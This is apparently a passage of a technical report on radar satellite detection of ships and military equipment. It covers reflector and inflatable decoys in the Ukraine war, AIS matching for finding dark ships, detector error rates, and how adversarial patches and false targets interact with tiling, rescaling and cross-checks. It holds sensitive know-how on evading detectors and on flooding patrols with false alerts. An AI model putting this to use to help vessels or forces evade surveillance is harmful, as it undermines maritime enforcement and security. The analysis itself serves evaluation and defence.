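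CSBBNet's mAP50 was 88.7%, compared with 85.4% for YOLOv8-s, the best of four ordinary detectors trained on the same data. The table shows CSBBNet's lead over YOLOv8-s in percentage points.

| Measure | Reflectors | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Recall | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Average precision at 50% overlap | 5.1 | 1.6 |

It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the crosses. The team also tested a version of CSBBNet with standard layers in place of its three special modules. That version apparently still drew crosses, but its mAP50 was only 81.3%, below that of the larger YOLOv8-s with ordinary rectangles. Testing CSBBNet with rectangles would help answer the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't specify whether the team measured overlap between the crosses or between the rectangles around them, which could affect the comparison.

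In one of the paper's sample images, all three ordinary detectors shown reported a group of reflectors as several ships. In another, all three reported a real ship as a group of reflectors, because the ship had a cross-shaped bright point of its own. This error could hide a ship from an operator who filters out suspected decoys. The paper doesn't report how often either error occurred. It also tested only detectors whose training data included thousands of labelled reflectors, while most monitoring services would have detectors trained only on ships.

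### Cues that separate a reflector from a ship

A cross is weak evidence on its own, since any strong point on a hull can produce one. Processing that reduces the spread of bright points also shortens the cross. In a sharp image, the spaces between bright points are more useful than the cross, because grouped reflectors have water between them while a ship has a continuous hull.

Polarisation, the direction in which the radar wave vibrates, gives a more physical test. Some radars measure the echo $S_{HH}$ of a horizontally polarised wave and the echo $S_{VV}$ of a vertically polarised one. An ideal three-bounce reflector returns both equally, while an ideal double bounce, such as the one between a hull and the water, reverses the sign of one. Software can therefore compare

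$$P_{\text{odd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}|S_{HH}+S_{VV}|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{even}} = \tfrac{1}{2}|S_{HH}-S_{VV}|^2.$$

$P_{\text{even}}$ is zero for the ideal reflector, and $P_{\text{odd}}$ is zero for the ideal double bounce. A real ship has many surfaces and usually returns a mixture of the two. Several studies that *CSBBNet* reviews use polarisation in this way. Sentinel-1 transmits only one of the two polarisations at a time, so its standard images don't allow this comparison.

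Other studies distinguish reflectors from ships by how the echo changes with radar frequency, or by motion, because a floating reflector and a heavy ship move differently on the waves. Most of this work uses one-dimensional profiles of echo strength against distance. Those profiles suit a missile's radar, but a satellite service would need methods that work on images.

Viewing a target from several angles also helps distinguish decoys from ships, because a many-sided reflector looks much the same from most directions, while a ship's echo changes as different surfaces come into view. The Finnish satellite company ICEYE lists repeated images from different angles as one of three things needed to recognise a decoy, along with image quality and good recognition software. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* describes a June 2026 test with the Danish armed forces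 that included metal decoys designed to imitate the echoes of real equipment. ICEYE sells the images and the software, and it published no detection rates from the test.

### Reflectors beside bridges in 2022

The first well-documented decoys of this kind in the war were two barges covered in radar reflectors. According to Covert Shores' *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*, Russian forces towed them to the Kerch bridge around 29 June 2022. The Russian fleet normally used the barges for target practice, but the site's analysts thought they were at the bridge to confuse missiles. They were gone by 10 September, according to Covert Shores' *OSINT*, which also says analysts never worked out what the barges were supposed to achieve.

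A case on the Dnipro river near Kherson is more relevant to satellites. That summer, SAR data seemed to show a pontoon bridge beside a damaged railway bridge. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reports that optical satellite images showed that there was no pontoon bridge, and sharper ones then revealed reflectors in the water. This is good evidence that reflectors can produce a false object in a real SAR image. But the article mentions no detection software, so people probably misread the image.

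It is less certain whether Russia meant to create a false bridge. Britain's defence ministry judged that the reflectors were probably there to hide the real bridge from SAR and possibly from missile targeting equipment, according to Espreso's *Russia installs precision strike protection equipment on bridges near Kherson* (2022). The spread of their bright radar returns might have obscured damage or repairs. The War Zone found their purpose unclear because the rockets hitting the bridges did not use radar guidance.

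### The 2026 reports from Ukraine

*Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (Intelligence Online, 24 September 2026) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence service, the GUR, was seeing more false positives in SAR images of high-value targets. The GUR attributed them to a new generation of Russian decoys. It had turned to its supplier, ICEYE, to discuss how the satellites take their images and to try to adapt. According to a photo caption, the Russian firm Rusbal now makes inflatable decoys whose treated outer skin gives a credible radar signature.

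An untreated inflatable decoy is mostly air and fabric, which reflect radar weakly, so it may fool a camera but still look wrong in a SAR image. Treating the skin to reflect radar more strongly could remove that clue. If the skin also blocks the radar beam, the decoy would cast a shadow, which a false vehicle injected by a jammer usually lacks.

Intelligence Online is the only source for the rise in false positives, its cause and the approach to ICEYE. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph, supports parts of the background. It confirms that Russia's defence ministry has ordered decoys from Rusbal. It also describes a Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, that advertises inflatables with imitation thermal and radio-frequency signatures, though the advertising doesn't show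 that they work against satellites. Militarnyi cautions that the 10 billion roubles of imports under the customs code that Chinese decoy makers use can't all be assumed to be decoys, because the code also covers sports and tourism goods.

False positives can rise because there are more decoys, even if each one is no more convincing than before. If each decoy has a 20% chance of passing as real, 50 decoys cause 10 false positives on average, and 100 cause 20. More frequent imaging could have a similar effect. To distinguish these causes from better decoys, the GUR would need to know how many decoys its satellites had imaged and what share of them it had mistaken for real equipment.

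### Software, analysts or both?

The public summary of Intelligence Online's article does not specify who or what made the errors. The article is tagged "Satim", the name of a company whose software recognises objects in SAR images. ICEYE and Satim sell a joint product that supplies images with automated detections, according to SpaceWar. The GUR may use this or similar software, but the tag is not evidence that it does, or that the software made the errors.

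Human error is just as plausible. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* explains that ships look blurred in SAR images, that their brightest parts may not be the ones a person expects, and that even experienced analysts are less certain than they are with optical images. Tanks and missile launchers probably cause similar problems.

"False positive" can also refer to errors at different stages of the same process. Suppose a detector reports 12 of 20 decoys as launchers, and an analyst rejects 9 of the 12. The software has made 12 false detections, but only 3 reach the final intelligence report. If the detector reports none of the decoys but an analyst working from the full image mistakes 3 of them for launchers, the report again contains 3 errors, all made by the analyst.

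Evidence that a decoy fooled a person usually comes from what the person did. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a particular trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check the trench, which is strong evidence that the call deceived them. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, presents the idea that decoys would also mislead automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

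Showing that a decoy fooled a detector requires the detector's output, including its boxes and confidence scores, from images in which the true objects are known. It also requires similar images without the decoy, since the detector might have reported something there anyway. A missile strike on a decoy doesn't by itself prove that either the detector or the crew was fooled. The crew may have trusted the detector, misread the image or decided that a doubtful target was worth a missile.

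The Danish test could have separated the two, because the Danish forces knew which objects were decoys. Analysts could have judged the images first without the detector's boxes and then with them. If they had accepted more decoys with the boxes, the software would have made their judgement worse.

People and networks can also fail on different decoys, so a decoy that fools an analyst may not fool a detector, and vice versa. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that recognition software on drones can counter decoys that deceive the human eye, although it needs constant new data as the enemy adapts.

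### Why a decoy needs no knowledge of the model

An attack optimised against one network may lose much of its effect on another, as the simulated reflectors designed to get vehicles mislabelled did. A decoy imitates the object itself, as a jammer's faithful copy of a ship does, so it has a good chance of fooling any useful detector, including those its maker has never seen.

The limit on the operator's side comes from probability. For an image $x$,

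$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid x)}{P(\text{decoy}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{real})}{p(x\mid\text{decoy})}\times\frac{N_{\text{real}}}{N_{\text{decoy}}},$$

where $N_{\text{real}}$ and $N_{\text{decoy}}$ are the numbers of real launchers and decoys in the area. With 10 launchers and 30 decoys that look identical on radar, any one of them has a 25% chance of being real. If some detail is four times as likely to appear with a real launcher, seeing it raises the chance to 57%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 84%. A repeat image from the same angle may add little, because the decoy would look the same again, while a new angle may reveal something its maker got wrong.

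Decoys also become less effective once the other side has identified some. Maurin expects a new imitation to work best when a system first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. ICEYE says it used data from the Danish test to refine its recognition models. But decoy makers can respond without a copy of the retrained model by imaging their decoys and real equipment with a radar, looking for the remaining differences and trying to remove them.

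## Searching for dark ships: what an attack changes across a whole scene

Coast guards use radar images to decide which ships to investigate, so an attack matters to them only if it changes that decision. They are often searching for dark ships, which do not broadcast their position. A detector running over a whole scene already misses many ships and reports many false ones, so an attack on one ship barely changes its error counts, even if that ship is the one the coast guard needed to find. Other sensors could expose many attacks, but researchers have hardly tested this.

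### From a radar image to a list of dark ships

Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require AIS on larger vessels and passenger ships, but not on small craft. More than 2 million small fishing vessels rarely use it, according to *Ask Global Fishing Watch* (Vargas Poulsen, 2026), an explainer from a nonprofit that maps fishing by satellite. A crew can also switch AIS off or broadcast a false position.

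The search for dark ships has three steps:

1. A detector finds ships in a satellite image.
2. Software compares each detection with the AIS records from around that time.
3. Detections with no matching record go on a list of possible dark ships for analysts to investigate.

Vargas Poulsen describes the first step for optical images with a resolution of 3 m. Boats 5 to 10 m long cover a handful of pixels, so the detector confuses them with sun glint, whitecaps and wakes. The detector produces a "noisy pool" of detections, each with a confidence score and estimates of length, speed and heading. Sun glint doesn't affect radar, but rocks, breaking waves and speckle cause false alarms.

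Matching is difficult because the AIS message and the image rarely have the same timestamp. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) uses the closest AIS record within 20 minutes of a Sentinel-1 image. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 6 km in that time, so the software has to estimate where the ship was when the radar passed. The ship's motion also shifts its position in the radar image, and the software has to allow for that error.

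Li (2025) matches ships by course and size as well as position. A matching cost of this kind has the general form

$$C_{ij} = w_p\,\Delta_{\text{position}} + w_s\,\Delta_{\text{size}} + w_c\,\Delta_{\text{course}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between detection $i$ and AIS record $j$, and the weights $w$ set how much each difference counts. The software then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. In this example, it rejects any pair that costs more than 5:

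| | AIS record 1 | AIS record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A | 2 | 3 |
| Ship B | 3 | 9 |

If the software matched the pair with the lowest mismatch score first, it would match ship A with record 1. Ship B would be left with record 2, at a score of 9, so the software would wrongly list it as dark. Matching A with record 2 and B with record 1 gives a total score of 6 and accounts for both ships.

Li's detector reached an average precision (AP50) of 90.3% on radar images and 98.6% on optical ones. Matching accuracy was similar, at 91.33% for radar and 91.74% for optical, but the association rate was 74.24% for radar and 96.03% for optical. If this rate is the share of detected ships that received a match, then of every 100 ships detected in radar images, about 26 had no match, 68 had the right one and 6 had the wrong one. Wrong matches could help a dark ship, because a ship matched to another ship's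 AIS record drops off the list of unmatched ships.

Many ships on the list are doing nothing unusual. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a 2024 study of five years of radar images, found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of other vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Slightly under half of the vessels were fishing vessels, so nearly half of all vessels had no public track. The share varies by region. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

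Merchant ships have been going dark in the Strait of Hormuz, crossing without AIS to avoid Iranian attacks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kpler and Airbus Link Up with New Ship Surveillance System* (2026). Traders will pay to know where these ships are. In October 2026, the data company Kpler agreed to combine its AIS network with optical images from Airbus satellites. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that one aim is to distinguish crews who falsify their position from crews whose navigation signals are being jammed by someone else.

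Dark ships can also introduce errors into a model's training data. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness* uses AIS to label its training images and takes its examples of empty sea from places with no AIS-confirmed vessel. Some of those places contain ships that weren't broadcasting, so the model learns to treat these ships as empty water, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The effect is probably small where most ships broadcast but could be serious in a fishing ground where most do not.

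### How good detectors are without an attack

The attacks on SAR ship detectors described earlier used datasets of small images, where detectors often score above 90%. Detection is harder in whole scenes. *LS-SSDD-v1.0*, a 2020 dataset paper, tested 30 detectors on large Sentinel-1 scenes. The table gives the best result in each setting, not always from the same detector.

| Part of the scenes | Best mean average precision | Best share of ships found |
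|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75.7% | 78.5% |
| Near shore | 47.7% | 54.3% |
| Open sea | 91.3% | 93.2% |

Newer detectors still score lower on LS-SSDD than on datasets of smaller images. Jia (2025) modified a YOLO detector to find small ships and reached an AP50 of 77.2% on LS-SSDD, only about 1.5 points above the best score from 2020. The same detector reached 91% on HRSID, whose images are smaller and mostly sharper. On SSDD, whose images are also small, a model in *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) reached 95.2% even in crowded scenes near shore. The coast alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores on LS-SSDD, where ships are very small relative to the scene and most of the scene contains no ships.

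Even without an attack, the best of the 30 detectors missed about 46% of ships near the shore. The attenuation patch of 2026 produced a miss rate of 41.3% on small images. These figures come from different detectors and datasets, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a crew could evade detection about as well by staying close to the coast as by using the patch.

A test on whole scenes would also have to separate the ships an attack hides from those the detector would miss anyway. Suppose the detector finds 54 of 100 ships near the shore. An attack that hides 40% of those 54 removes about 22 detections, raising the number of missed ships from 46 to 68. A paper that reported only the 68% miss rate would make the attack look about three times as effective as it was.

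It is hard to predict whether attacks would work better or worse in whole scenes. A slight change to the image may be enough to make a detector miss a small ship that it barely detects, but a small ship also gives the attacker very few pixels to work with.

### False alarms in one scene

An LS-SSDD scene measures 24,000 by 16,000 pixels, according to both *Optimizing ship detection efficiency in SAR images* (2022) and *Enhancing, Refining, and Fusing* (2025). The first lists 15 scenes and the second lists 30, perhaps because each scene has two polarisations. Each scene holds about 5,860 squares of 256 by 256 pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.043 false detections per square without an attack, which would amount to about 250 false ships per scene.

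This estimate is rough because a rate of 0.043 over 100 test images means only about four false detections. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 60 to 600 per scene. The test images also came from a dataset in which every image contains a ship. In a real scene, empty water may lower the rate, while cities and farmland that the detector never saw in training may raise it.

*LS-SSDD-v1.0* shows how much those missing backgrounds matter. When the training data included tiles without ships, the false-alarm rate fell from 76.3% to 26.3% for Faster R-CNN and from 38.8% to 5.4% for RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, though some detectors found slightly fewer real ships. The false-alarm rate appears to be the share of reported ships that are false. The dataset has 6,015 ships in 15 scenes, or about 400 per scene. On that reading, if Faster R-CNN found 300 of the ships in a scene,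 it would also report about 110 false ones after training with empty tiles, or about 960 after training without them.

AIS matching makes the problem worse in a search for dark ships. It removes most broadcasting ships from the list but leaves nearly all the false detections, because waves and rocks have no AIS records. The next table assumes that the detector finds 300 real ships, that half of them broadcast, and that all matches are correct.

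| Basis for the estimate | False detections | False share of all detections | False share of the dark-ship list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained with empty tiles | 110 | 27% | 42% |
| Clean rate from the 2026 patch study | 250 | 45% | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained without empty tiles | 960 | 76% | 86% |

In the middle row, the list has 400 entries, of which 150 are real dark ships. An attack that hides one ship leaves 399 entries, and one that adds a false detection makes 401. Nobody could spot either change from the length of the list, which varies far more with the weather.

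### What tiling does to an attack

A crew can't know where their ship will fall within a tile, because that depends on where the satellite's image begins and how the operator cuts it up. They therefore can't rely on a pattern that must appear in a particular part of the tile. A pattern fixed to the ship avoids that problem, but the ship's position can still affect detection. Neural networks shrink an image in steps as they process it, so moving a ship by even a few pixels can change the detector's score for it.

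Overlapping tiles also give the detector another chance to detect some ships. Zhao and colleagues describe HRSID's images as 800 pixels wide with a 25% overlap. Each new tile therefore starts 600 pixels after the last, and a third of the positions along each axis fall in two tiles. The table shows how this affects a small ship away from the edge of the scene, if an attack hides it in any one tile 41% of the time.

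| Tiles containing the ship | Share of positions | Chance that all of them miss the ship, if the results are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 41% |
| 2 | 44% | 17% |
| 4 | 11% | 3% |

Averaged over all positions, the attack would succeed 26% of the time if the results in different tiles were independent. The true rate is probably closer to 41%, because the ship's own pixels are the same in every tile. Overlap makes false ships easier to create, since one false box in any tile is enough. It also increases the area that the detector searches by 78%, which could add ordinary false alarms.

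Rescaling can damage a fine pattern. Suppose the software shrinks an 800-pixel tile to 640 pixels, so that every five pixels become four. Simple averaging would turn changes of +10, −10, +10, −10 and +10 in five neighbouring pixels into changes of +6, −2, −2 and +6 in four. If the software halved the image instead, each +10 would cancel a −10 and the pattern would almost disappear. In the desert test with a Jeep, shrinking one digital patch by about a tenth made it useless. Zhang and colleagues don't list rescaling among the changes they used to train their radar patch.

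Brightness scaling has a similar effect. The basic detector that Paolo and colleagues supplied with their xView3 competition rescales every tile so that its values run from 0 to 1. If the brightest point in a tile is 100, lowering a ship's pixel from 50 to 40 changes the scaled value from 0.5 to 0.4. But the crew doesn't control what else is in the tile, and if it also contains an oil platform with a brightness of 500, the same change lowers the scaled value only from 0.10 to 0.08.

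These obstacles apply mainly to an attacker at sea. An intruder who alters the tiles after the software has cut and scaled them avoids these obstacles, and one who alters the full scene can allow for them if they know the operator's settings. The operator could respond by running the detector again with the tiles cut in different places. This would add little delay, since the winning xView3 model took about 13 minutes to process a scene on one graphics processor, and Skylight's users typically wait five hours for Sentinel-1 detections, according to Beukema and colleagues. The second run might recover some hidden ships, but an attacker could counter it by training the pattern on many tile positions.

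### One missed ship or many false ones

When the detector misses a dark ship, the ship doesn't appear on the operator's list, so the coast guard doesn't know to look again. It may discover the miss only when the ship unloads illegal fish or damages a cable. A false ship wastes the coast guard's time, but investigating it may reveal the attack.

The harm from false ships depends on how many alerts the operator can investigate. Suppose analysts have time for 40 of the 400 alerts on the list and choose them at random. Each real dark ship on the list then has a 10% chance of being chosen. Adding 100 false ships lowers that chance to 8%, and an attacker would need to add 400 to lower it to 5%. That many extra alerts in one scene would probably reveal the interference to the operator.

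Far fewer false ships could do the same damage in a small area. If a marine reserve usually produces two alerts per pass and the patrol boat can check only one, each real ship has a 50% chance of a visit. Two convincing false ships would reduce that to 25%. At 20 knots, a round trip to a false ship 100 km away would also take the boat more than five hours.

Operators may also react to false ships in ways that help the attacker, so an attack that only adds ships can end up hiding real ones. Raising the confidence threshold shortens the list of detections, but it also removes real ships with low scores, which are likely to include small fishing boats. A filter that rejects suspected false targets can remove real ships too.

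### Which checks would expose the attack

Operators can compare the detector's list of ships with AIS, later radar images, optical images and each ship's movements. Most published results for these checks come from conditions in which nobody was trying to defeat them.

| Check | A ship hidden from the detector | A false ship | Tested against an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Exposed only if it is broadcasting | Stays on the dark-ship list | No test found |
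| Repeat radar passes | Rarely exposed if it is moving | Exposed if it stays in one place | No test found |
| Optical images | Exposed in daylight and clear weather, if the image is taken soon enough | Exposed if nothing is there; a physical decoy requires a sharp image | One wartime case, with no measured success rate |
| Motion | Not exposed without another sensor to track it | Exposed if it moves implausibly | Simulated, using boats approaching a shore |

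Checking detections against AIS broadcasts is weakest in the search for dark ships. If a ship is broadcasting but the detector doesn't report it, the unmatched AIS record prompts the operator to look again. The detector may have missed the ship, or its broadcast position may be false. But a crew trying to stay hidden would switch AIS off, leaving no record to compare. AIS doesn't expose a false ship either, because a detection with no matching broadcast is listed as a possible dark ship.

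Each Sentinel-1 satellite covers most coastal waters every 12 days, according to Paolo and colleagues. A ship travelling at 10 knots could cover more than 5,000 km in that time, so a second pass can't confirm that it was there. Repeat images are much more useful for identifying objects that don't move, which is why Skylight's detector already receives older images of the same place. They might also expose a decoy that stays anchored for weeks. Commercial radar satellites can return much sooner, which would make the check more useful for moving ships.

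**Optical images.** Analysts can check a radar image against an optical one. A false ship that a jammer adds to the radar image won't appear in the optical image, and a pattern that fools a radar detector doesn't hide a ship from an optical detector. In the wartime case in the table, optical images exposed the false bridge near Kherson, though it may not have been a deliberate deception. Nobody has measured how often this check works.

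Timing limits how much an optical image can prove. A ship travelling at 10 knots could be anywhere within a circle 37 km across after one hour, or 74 km across after two. The Airbus images in the Kpler agreement cover a strip 60 km wide, so a well-aimed image could cover the whole circle one hour after the radar pass but not two hours after. If the operator waits five hours for the radar detection before ordering an optical image, the search area has already grown to about 27,000 square kilometres. Clouds or darkness can prevent the check altogether.

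**Motion.** *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) is the most direct test of cross-checks against an attacker, though it uses shore cameras rather than satellites. It studies uncrewed attack boats approaching a port. An attacker might hide these boats with an adversarial patch on the hull or disguise them as fishing or pleasure craft.

The patches were added digitally to camera images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, they hid 18% to 23% of the boats, compared with 5% to 8% against a different design of detector. The highest rate was 29%, against a detector from the same family as the one used to make the patch. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images and excludes boats that the detector had missed before the patch was added. A whole-scene radar test would need the same kind of control. None of the 420 attempts made the detector mistake an attack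 boat for a harmless one.

A simple comparison between sensors should catch a boat hidden from a camera, because a shore radar would still track it and the missing camera detection would raise an alarm. Reifschneider assumes this works without testing it. The satellite equivalent would compare radar and optical detections, but two satellites may pass hours apart, whereas a shore radar and camera cover the same water at the same time.

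A disguised boat defeats this comparison, because the camera detects it but labels it harmless. Reifschneider therefore tested two checks on whether a boat moved as its label would suggest, one based on its speed and the other on how fast it was closing on the port. Reifschneider took real AIS tracks of harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When boats labelled as pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-speed check flagged 94% to 95% of them and the speed check only about 12%. Together, the checks flagged 27% of boats on one slower, indirect approach, though its longer duration gave other defences more time.

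The checks also flagged 4.9% of harmless boats overall and 12.3% of harmless pleasure craft, so a busy marina could produce many false alarms. The tests used AIS tracks in place of radar tracks, which would have more gaps and errors. The simulated boats also didn't adapt to the defence beyond a few fixed routes.

Satellites offer less information about motion because each image is a snapshot. The gap between a moving ship and its wake in a radar image gives the ship's speed towards or away from the radar, and an operator could check whether that speed is plausible. A supposedly fast ship with no wake would be suspicious, though many real wakes are too faint to see. If a tanker's last AIS broadcast was five hours ago and 300 km from a new detection, the tanker would have needed to average 32 knots to get there, so the detection is almost certainly not that tanker. This check doesn't work for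 the many small boats that have never broadcast.
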